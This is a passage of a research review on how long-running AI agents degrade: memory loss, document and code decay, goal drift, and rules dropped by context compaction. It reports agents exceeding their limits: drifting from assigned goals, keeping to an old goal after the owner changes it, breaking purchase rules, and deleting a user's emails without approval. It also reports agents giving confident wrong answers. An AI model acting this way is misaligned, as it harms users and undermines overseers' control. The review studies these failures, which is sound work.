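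Warning the agent that its own notes may be unreliable also helps. When the researchers used GEPA to improve the prompt of an agent with badly degraded lessons, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt GEPA selected instructed the agent to treat any saved strategy as a tentative hint and to trust the examples in front of it.

None of this stops an agent from applying a good lesson to the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a direct solution, filing each lesson under the type of task that produced it and using it only for tasks of that type. Their agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-Next, repaired programs of nine types over twelve rounds. It could save a lesson of up to 360 characters, but only after the lesson had improved its results on tests of the same type.

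In each of eight runs, the agent accepted one lesson, always about boundary conditions. The lesson raised scores on boundary tasks by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, but when the agent used it everywhere, it lowered scores on one other type of task by 0.461 and on several more by smaller amounts. The average score over the whole run was 0.775 with no lessons, 0.713 with the lesson applied to every task and 0.816 with the lesson applied only to boundary tasks. The lessons and the test results behind these figures are the same, so the difference comes entirely from where the agent used the lessons.

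The result held in 27 further runs with the types in different orders. The agent averaged 0.793 with no lessons, 0.785 with shared lessons and 0.848 with lessons kept to their own type. It saved 63 lessons in these runs, and none lowered its next test score. Strict testing mattered less once each lesson was limited to its own type. A looser rule for accepting lessons let in 11 harmful ones out of 287 but led to a higher final score than the strict rule, 0.953 compared with 0.862.

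In these runs, the agent was given a label for each task's type. When a trained classifier had to predict the type instead, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810, and 14 of the 46 saved lessons hurt performance on some other type. Deliberately giving the agent the wrong lesson was worse than giving it none. Cheng and colleagues found no clear benefit from lessons with GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored 0.909 without them. An invoice agent has an advantage because the supplier's name is printed on every invoice and can serve as the label. The agent could save the delivery lesson under the timber merchant's name and never retrieve it for the plumber's invoices.

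## Does a long-running agent still know what it was told?

An agent can file its notes under the right supplier and still get the facts wrong. Suppose the owner tells the invoice agent in January that the timber merchant allows 30 days to pay. In April the merchant shortens this to 14 days, and in June the owner asks when the latest bill is due. The agent has to use the 14-day terms, not the old ones, the plumber's terms or a guess.

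Tests of whether an agent remembers what it was told usually ask a question at the end of a long history. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks 500 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question in the standard version. Some questions concern facts that changed, and for 30 of the 500 the right reply is "I don't know". Each question is asked only once, after the whole history, so a wrong answer does not show when the agent lost the fact.

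AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, tests agents on the same questions at ten points in a growing history. The first release, in May 2026, had seven scenarios and fourteen models. The current version has different scenarios and models, so figures in older summaries no longer apply.

### Four ways to lose a fact

AgingBench distinguishes four mechanisms: compression, interference, revision and maintenance.

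A compression failure happens when the agent loses a fact while writing or rewriting its memory. In session 4, one simulated user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna rewrote its summary of the user after every session under a word limit, and the line about the brand moved towards the end as the summary grew. Between sessions 30 and 35, every new summary was too long, so the harness cut off the end. The brand was lost, and the agent then answered "Not specified" when asked about it.

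In interference, the fact is still in memory but similar facts get in the way. Another user gives a library membership number, 46912, in the first session. Later sessions mention an uncle's number and a cousin's, and the agent may answer with one of those. (Chen and colleagues used the same word for harm to an agent's performance on other kinds of work.)

Revision concerns facts that change. For example, a user moves from one coworking space to another, and the agent names an old one. Some questions require the agent to use the whole series of changes, such as how many coworking spaces the user has had.

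Maintenance covers losses that follow a change to the system itself. At session 30, the researchers replace the model that writes the memory, keep the stored memory and the model that reads it the same, and compare the result with a run without the replacement. When GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost an extra 18 percentage points of its facts. The reverse replacement reduced the loss by 21 points. Switching to a newer model can also increase the loss. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in a system that condenses old sessions into a summary, the extra loss was 64 points.

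### Planting facts and their rivals

A language model helped to write a library of facts and conversations for six scenarios, including a research assistant, a project record and a personal organiser. An ordinary program then assembles each history from the library, so the same settings always produce the same text. The main histories have 50 dated sessions and about 122,000 tokens. Into each one, the program plants:

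- twelve facts about the user, all stated in the first eight sessions, each with twelve rivals (the same kind of fact about someone else) and six exchanges that mention the topic without giving an answer
- three details that change, with 24 versions each, and two similar details that never change, for comparison
- three chains of facts from different sessions, such as the name of the user's budgeting app and the bank it works with, each with a similar chain about another person
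- one group to count, such as the vendors at a festival, with near misses such as a vendor the user considered but did not hire

The program records when each item appears, so it can work out the correct answer at any point in the history.

At each of ten checkpoints, from session 8 to session 50, the harness freezes the agent's memory and the agent answers questions from it. Saving the questions would remind the agent of the facts and raise its later scores, while saving a wrong answer could lower them. One memory system changes its store whenever it searches, so the researchers query a copy. All twelve facts are in place by session 8, so any later drop in accuracy on them must come from what the agent has since read or rewritten.

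A program scores the answers against the key. Nearly all the questions are answerable, since GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, got 99.0% of them right with the full history in its context. But the histories are artificial and unusually crowded, because the researchers packed the competing facts of 200 sessions into 50. For example, a user may change coworking space every other session, which few people do. AgingBench is therefore better for comparing memory systems than for predicting how soon a real agent will decline.

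### No memory system is best at everything

Each mechanism has its own measure:

- compression: the share of facts no longer in memory at session 50
- interference: the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory
- revision: the share of changed details for which the agent gives another version instead of the current one at session 50
- maintenance: the extra share of stored facts that disappears after the model is replaced

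The table shows the losses in percentage points for seven of the ten memory systems, all with GPT-6 Luna. Lower is better.

| What the agent keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exchange, found by search (plain retrieval) | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| A notebook it edits after each session | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| One summary, rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
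| The latest session and a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| Pages and topic summaries (MemoryOS) | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Short entries extracted by SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

No system has the lowest loss in every column. Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return outdated ones. The system that keeps the latest session and a summary rarely gives an outdated value, but by session 50 it has lost 97% of the facts the user stated early on.

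The columns have to be read together because the revision measure counts an answer as wrong only if it names another version. An agent that remembered nothing and admitted it would get a perfect score on that measure.

The result is also less stark than it sounds, because SimpleMem is within 8 points of the best system in every column. With Claude Haiku 5.5, SimpleMem and the notebook are both within 5 points of the best system on all four measures. Each figure averages only 18 histories, and results varied widely between them, so differences that small could be due to chance.

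Other benchmarks also show that the best memory system depends on the test. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems on five published performance benchmarks, and none came first on all five. Wang and colleagues found that no type of memory worked well in all their tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mem0 correctly answered 49% of questions about a single corrected fact, but 7% of those that required combining several facts.

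The ranking of memory systems can also change as the history grows. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) simulated nine weeks of chats and emails for six users. After three weeks, a memory with a fixed size limit answered 81.2% of questions correctly, and a growing graph of facts answered 75.9%. After nine weeks, the graph had risen to 90.4%, while the limited memory had fallen to 78.4% because it had dropped early facts to make room for new ones. A firm that chose its agent's memory after a three-week trial could therefore have picked the one that did worse after nine.

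### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

With plain retrieval, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on the planted facts fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. Every fact was still in the store, but a search returns only the few exchanges that best match the query. As other matching exchanges accumulated, the search often no longer returned the right one.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. This degradation was silent, because the model rarely said that it did not know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. However, AgingBench told the agents to reply with only a name or a number, which discourages them from admitting ignorance, so Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as only indicative.

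Spencer's test included questions that called for abstention, but wrong answers were still far more common than admissions of ignorance. With the most accurate memory system, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 132 errors in 972 answers. It asserted something specific and wrong in 124 of them (94%) and abstained in only 8. With a less accurate system that searched for similar records, it made 263 errors and abstained in 98 of them. An agent with a better memory may therefore be wrong less often but give less warning when it is. When a second model judged the answers, the most accurate system still had the highest share of confident errors, though the share was 85%. Spencer designed that system and has released it as a software library, so an independent test would be valuable.

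An agent can find the right fact and still not use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. When the set held the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact, it answered 33 correctly (44.6%). The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the answer was the outdated value.

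These are small models, and the design made them unusually likely to choose the outdated value. The "current" facts were invented, such as Thomas Kyd being the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while many outdated ones were true and familiar from training. A supplier's old payment terms would not be familiar from training, so a model would not favor them for that reason.

Deleting old values when new ones arrive is a risky remedy, because a model that deletes the wrong entry permanently loses a fact. In *StaleBench* (2026), 98.0% of answers were correct when GLM-4.6 decided what to delete and 80.7% when a smaller model did. Even GLM-4.6 deleted every version of 1.3% of the facts. It is safer to mark an old value as replaced and leave it out of the search results, as Poikarayil and colleagues suggest.

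### Locating the fault

An agent with a wrong answer may have failed to write the fact down, failed to find it, or failed to use it. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions:

- P1 is the agent's accuracy with its own memory and its own search.
- P2 is its accuracy with perfect retrieval. Whatever the agent searches for, it receives the items in its own memory that hold the right value or a rival.
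- P3 is its accuracy with the original evidence. The agent receives the exchanges in which the user stated the right value or a rival.

Neither P2 nor P3 marks which value is right, so the agent still has to choose. The errors follow by subtraction:

read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

utilisation error = 1 − P3

The three add up to 1 − P1, the agent's total error rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invoice agent answers 60% of questions about suppliers' terms correctly. It reaches 70% with perfect retrieval from its own notes and 95% with the suppliers' original emails. The read error is then 10 points, the write error 25 and the utilisation error 5. Better search could raise accuracy to 70% at most, so the firm should first change how the agent takes notes. Another agent might also score 60% but reach 92% with perfect retrieval and 95% with the emails. Its notes are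 nearly complete, so better search would fix most of its errors.

One of the benchmark's questions shows such a difference. A user's budgeting app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while a man called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, the researchers asked which bank the user's app works with. With six of the seven memory systems tested, GPT-6 Luna wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three of those six, including plain retrieval, gave the right answer at P2, so the fault was in their search. Plain retrieval had found the sentences about both banks but not the one identifying CoinWatch as Alex's app.

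The other three, including Mem0, recovered only at P3. Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had saved nothing that linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The notebook, which gave the right answer from the start, had recorded which app belonged to whom.

The method can understate utilisation error, because P3 gives the agent clean evidence without the clutter it normally sees. At session 50, an agent using Mem0 failed on 2% of questions when given clean evidence, but on 20% when the researchers mixed the same evidence into what the agent had retrieved. Zhu and colleagues therefore present the three errors as a guide to where a repair should start, not as an exact division of causes. Agents that keep their whole memory in the prompt have no search step to replace, so for these the researchers instead check whether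 the right value is in the text.

### What a stronger model repairs

A better model helps with the parts of the work the model does itself. The table shows percentage accuracy at session 50 on facts stated early in the history.

| What the agent uses | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 8 | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| A notebook it edits | 19 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
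| Plain retrieval | 58 | 62 | 62 | 69 |
| The latest session and a summary | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna raised accuracy by 68 points with the notebook, which the model writes and reads, but by only 4 points with plain retrieval. In plain retrieval, the model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but the search index determines which exchanges it gets. A stronger model may not help even where it does the writing, as the last row shows. The system in that row limits its summary to about 2% of the length of the history it replaces, and no model in the table kept the facts within that limit.

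These are mostly small, inexpensive models, so the benchmark doesn't show how the largest ones would do. *MemoryTax* (2026) offers some evidence from a test with a history of 19 sessions. GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with Mem0 and 74% with the full history. GPT-6 Luna scored 80% with Mem0 and 92% with the full history, and the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with either. Building Mem0's memory with Opus 5.5 cost $25.88, more than the $17.84 for answering all the questions from the full history. For an agent with a strong model and a history that fits in the context window, a separate memory system may therefore add cost without improving its answers.

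Having the full history does not help much with questions about the changes themselves. GPT-6 Luna was tested on longer AgingBench histories of 200 sessions, all of which it read before answering. When a detail had 6 versions, it named the current one 94% of the time, the previous one 92%, and the number of versions 92%. With 30 versions, these figures fell to 83%, 64% and 6%. The invoice agent would probably also struggle if asked how often the timber merchant had changed its prices. It could instead add a row to a spreadsheet at every change and count the rows.

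### Questions are easier than tasks

When an agent is asked a direct question, it knows what to look up. If the owner instead says "pay the timber merchant on the last possible day", the agent needs to know the current payment terms even though the owner hasn't mentioned them.

AgingBench tests this difference by turning its questions into requests. For example, it asks for an email to the user's current nutritionist instead of asking who the nutritionist is. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios tested. The agents could still complete the requests when given the evidence, so the wording explains little of the fall. Agents with search-based memories usually failed because they did not search for the right thing. Most failed replies still looked complete, such as a finished email to the wrong person, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. Scores on direct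 questions are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on how well an agent will do at work.

Agents also fail to act on facts they have retrieved. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct, latest value was among the retrieved memories in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30, and better retrieval barely changed this.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. Memory systems that get close to full marks on LoCoMo, an older question-and-answer benchmark, did poorly on MemoryArena. No combination of model and memory averaged more than 20% success, and none completed a single group travel plan.

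These low scores are weaker evidence of bad memory than they appear, because a task usually counts as completed only if every part is right. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with its full history made 76% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-purchase tasks. If each purchase had an independent 76% chance of success, it would complete about 19% of the tasks. Even an agent that remembered everything might fail the travel-planning tasks, which have 30 slots to fill per person.

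MemoryArena is closer to real work than AgingBench, but AgingBench isolates the effect of memory better because it also tests the agent with the evidence supplied. A tester could combine the two approaches by giving the invoice agent a timber bill in June and checking the due date it enters in the ledger. If the date is wrong, the tester can restore the ledger, give the agent the merchant's April email and run the same bill again.

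## Does the work itself decay when agents keep revising it?

An agent with a perfect memory could still damage the building firm's ledger. If it changes a €1,480 bill to €1,840 while regrouping the ledger by supplier, the error is in the firm's own file, and every later edit starts from a file that contains it.

### Changing a document and changing it back

Measuring such damage normally requires an expert to write a correct version of the document after every edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using reversible edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each instruction with one that undoes it. For example, a model has to split a non-profit's accounts into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so the original serves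 as the answer key.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits do not require. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. Every edit ran in a new session with no history, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the document.

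A program written for each field then scores the result from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table shows average scores for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
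|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost about 25 points on average, while the average loss across all 19 was about 50. A short test would have missed some large differences. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20 edits.

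Laban and colleagues describe the loss for the top models as 25% of the document's content. That is a loose reading of the score, since one wrong quantity can lower it by far more than its share of the text. But the scores may also slightly overstate how well the models did. In about one in six of the edits the researchers checked, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which makes the edit easier to reverse.

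The damage varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python programs practically intact, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which an owner might notice because the file shrinks. Stronger models kept most of the content but introduced errors, which were more likely to go unnoticed.

### What made the damage worse

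Larger documents degraded more. In a separate test in five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8, although the difference was only 0.4 points after the first two edits.

The variety of edits mattered most. GPT-5.4 finished about 20 points higher when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times than when it rotated through different pairs. A tester who repeats one edit will therefore underestimate the damage from a normal mix of work.

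The researchers gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with it, by 3 to 9 points after 20 edits. They had to process two to five times as much text and often still rewrote documents by hand. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checking steps and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of such systems. Newer models will probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

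### One per cent per edit

Suppose every edit damages 1% of whatever is still intact. After n edits, the intact share is

0.99<sup>n</sup>

If each edit loses 1% of the content that is still intact, about 61% of the document remains intact after 50 edits. To keep 90% intact, the loss per edit would have to be about 0.2%.

This model assumes that damage comes in small, equal amounts, but Laban and colleagues found that it did not in DELEGATE-52. Round trips in which a score fell by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every AI model, yet half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no such drop.

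Now suppose that each edit has a 2.5% chance of ruining 40% of what remains and otherwise does no harm. The average loss per edit is still 1%, and the average document is still 61% intact after 50 edits. But 28% of documents are undamaged, and the others are only about 45% intact on average. An owner who checked the first ten edits and then stopped would have a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. Running a quick check after every edit is safer, such as confirming that regrouping the ledger has not changed its total or number of rows.

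The model also assumes a constant rate of loss. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip, and at that rate it would have scored about 56 after 20 edits and 5 after 100. It actually scored 71.5 after 20 edits, and 58.7 after 100 in a longer experiment. One likely reason is that the edits began to repeat, and repeated edits do less harm.

A constant percentage also poorly describes edits that touch only a small part of a file. The invoice agent mostly adds rows to the ledger, a kind of edit that DELEGATE-52 excludes by design. The constant-percentage model also underestimates the decay when one error causes others, as often happens in software, where new code depends on old code.

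### Programs that agents extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing programs from scratch and then extending them. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and then three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier program, but no conversation history, and it never sees the tests.

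The benchmark reports three solve rates:

- core: the share of checkpoints where the program passes the tests of behaviour that the requirements explicitly describe
- isolated: the share where it passes all tests for the new checkpoint, including unusual inputs and error handling
- strict: the share where it also passes every test from earlier checkpoints

Two further measures describe the code itself. Erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. A function's complexity (formally, its cyclomatic complexity) is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every branch. The formulas are

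mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a function with complexity 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions, each with complexity 4 and 25 lines, also have a total mass of 200. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

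Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed these results in November 2026, with solve rates in percent:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 69.4 | 31.6 | 16.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) | 65.8 | 29.1 | 14.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 66.8 | 28.1 | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 74.0 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
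| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 72.5 | 27.6 | 13.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 71.9 | 27.6 | 12.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The gap between core and strict solve rates includes failures other than decay. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 136 checkpoints and all tests at 32, a difference of 104. At 74 of those 104, it failed a less obvious test of the new features. At the other 30, it got everything new right but failed an older test. The agent didn't necessarily break working code at those 30, because a mistake made at one checkpoint keeps failing the same test at every later one until the agent fixes it. The strict rate shows how often the whole program is correct, which is what a user needs, but it can count the same mistake many times.

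GPT-6 Astra leads the older GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints on the strict rate, so newer models have made little clear progress on this measure.

Growing erosion is more direct evidence of decay. In tests of 15 earlier models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in about as many. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for each new option. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub and found that erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those projects.

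The leaderboard now puts GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at 16%, below that average for human projects, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It also lists 83% of the model's lines as matching wasteful patterns, and verbosity cannot be 16% if it includes those lines.

Cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the instruction made the code cleaner at the start but didn't stop it from getting worse later. Erosion may still matter to the people who maintain the program, but the benchmark doesn't show that it causes agents' later failures.

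### Tracing a late failure to an early change

In the tests of earlier models, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The agents' own bad code may have caused the drop, or the later requirements may be harder. Testers cannot tell which from a fresh run when each task builds on the agent's own earlier program. Froger and colleagues started every task from correct code, but doing so removes the damage a tester may want to measure.

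*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark originally called *EvoClaw*, divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a substantial new piece of functionality. Agents attempt the same milestones in two versions of the benchmark. In the continuous version, the agent builds each milestone on its own earlier code, while in the independent version it starts each one from the project's real code at that point. Scores were above 80% in the independent version, but the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.0% in the continuous one. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent version and 21.1% in the continuous one.

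The scoring makes the fall look larger than the damage to the software. Each milestone's score is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

recall = required tests fixed / required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

A typical milestone has 17 tests to fix and about 6,200 that already pass and should keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 51 others has 100% recall and 26% precision, for a score of 41%, even though it broke less than 1% of the tests that passed before.

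Agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate, while damage to existing features built up. Deng and colleagues traced each newly failing test through the later milestones until the agent fixed the failure or the run ended. In the later milestones, a growing share of the failures came from faults in the agent's own earlier work. Most began as logic errors, in which the agent changed the right part of the program but did so incorrectly, although another language model made that judgement.

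Bad code may not explain the whole gap, because the continuous agents also worked with a long history. Midway through the projects, they took about 17% fewer turns per milestone than agents starting fresh. Agents similarly did less work per task when Froger and colleagues removed the resets. A further test could separate the two causes by giving the damaged code to a new agent with no history. The code would be the cause if the new agent scored about as low as the old one, and the history would be if it scored about as high as an agent starting from the project's real code.

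Feedback from tests gives an agent a chance to stop errors from spreading. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, provided it in 100 maintenance tasks drawn from real Python projects. One agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, a second agent changed the code, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of progress:

EvoScore = Σ γ<sup>i</sup>a<sub>i</sub> / Σ γ<sup>i</sup>

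Here a<sub>i</sub> is the share of the missing tests that the agent has gained by round i, or a negative number if the program now passes fewer tests than at the start. Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, so early shortcuts that cause trouble later lower the agent's score more.

Most of the 20 models tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Infrequent mistakes can produce rates this low, since an agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds cleanly only about 23% of the time. There is only weak evidence that breakages become more common as the work goes on, since the trend was upward for just 12 of the 20 models.

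## Do an agent's goals, rules and manner hold over long use?

An agent can keep its facts and files in order and still stop behaving as its owner asked, in ways that accuracy figures may not show. The invoice agent would depart from its goal if it began to put paying suppliers quickly ahead of keeping accurate books. It would break a standing rule if it entered a €2,300 invoice without asking, and its manner would change if the dry Friday report turned chatty.

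### Keeping to a goal under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement of goal drift. The agent manages a fund in a stock-trading simulation, and its system prompt gives it one goal, such as investing in companies with low emissions. Each step represents a quarter of the year, in which the agent reads news and emails and then trades. Some messages contain arguments for a competing goal, profit, but none contains an order to switch to it. The two goals require different stocks, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

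The main score compares two runs:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

Negative results count as zero. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the drift score is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, when the agent keeps unsuitable stocks it should have sold. This second score matters in a harder test, where the agent has to pursue profit as a temporary goal and then return to the goal of low emissions.

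Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. In 240 runs with a temporary goal, it never bought the wrong stocks after that goal ended, though it left a few unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal.

Sonnet's result depended on a prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal". When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, Sonnet and GPT-4o both drifted by more than 0.9 under pressure to cut emissions. A human fund manager might also give way to emails from investors, so some of this drift may come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

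Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell sharply, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these random replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

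### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in the original test. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Other models often named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

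The pressure test shows that a better model may not correct an agent's habits if it starts from the old conversation. A firm that upgrades its invoice agent would therefore be safer starting a new session. The test does not measure how often problems arise when one model takes over from another, because all the models inherited the same bad history.

An agent may also keep pursuing its old goal after its owner changes the instructions. In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one immediately.

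A short test of whether a model obeys its system prompt cannot replace these long runs. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models that adopted GPT-4o mini's drift.

### When compaction removes a rule

An agent may also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. If the owner gives the €2,000 rule in a message instead of in the system prompt, the rule is part of the conversation, and compaction can remove it just as it removes facts.

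Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent receives a rule, works on other things and is then asked to do something the rule forbids. One rule, a $100 limit on purchases, closely resembles the building firm's. Agents with the whole history in view never broke a rule. After one compaction of that history, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes. Agents given no rule took the forbidden action in 47%.

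For 81 of the compacted episodes, judge models checked whether the summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary contained it, and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. Agents whose summaries lacked the rule behaved much like agents that had never received it, so its absence could explain the violations without the agents having become less obedient.

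Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen kept the summaries very short, which raised the violation rates. In a separate comparison, summaries kept 88% of the rules with a limit of 300 words, but 23% with a limit of 15.

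Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced a reported accident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary omitted the instruction not to act until told.

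### How many rules survive?

Published figures for how much survives compression vary widely. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measured how many safety rules remained when Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed 20 agents' configuration files using the prompt from Claude Code. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on long programming and research tasks, and records of real users' sessions.

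| Test | Rules left after one compaction |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: rules inserted into long histories, average of several compaction methods | 17% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues: configuration files cut to half their length | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues: three rules against cheating in a programming task | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues: 269 instructions from users in 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

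The highest rate comes from the sessions closest to ordinary use, and the lowest comes partly from histories that the researchers assembled from separate conversations, where a summariser could more easily mistake an early rule for an outdated one. But retention was also low when Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints from actual software issues, with no compaction method keeping more than 28.6% of them.

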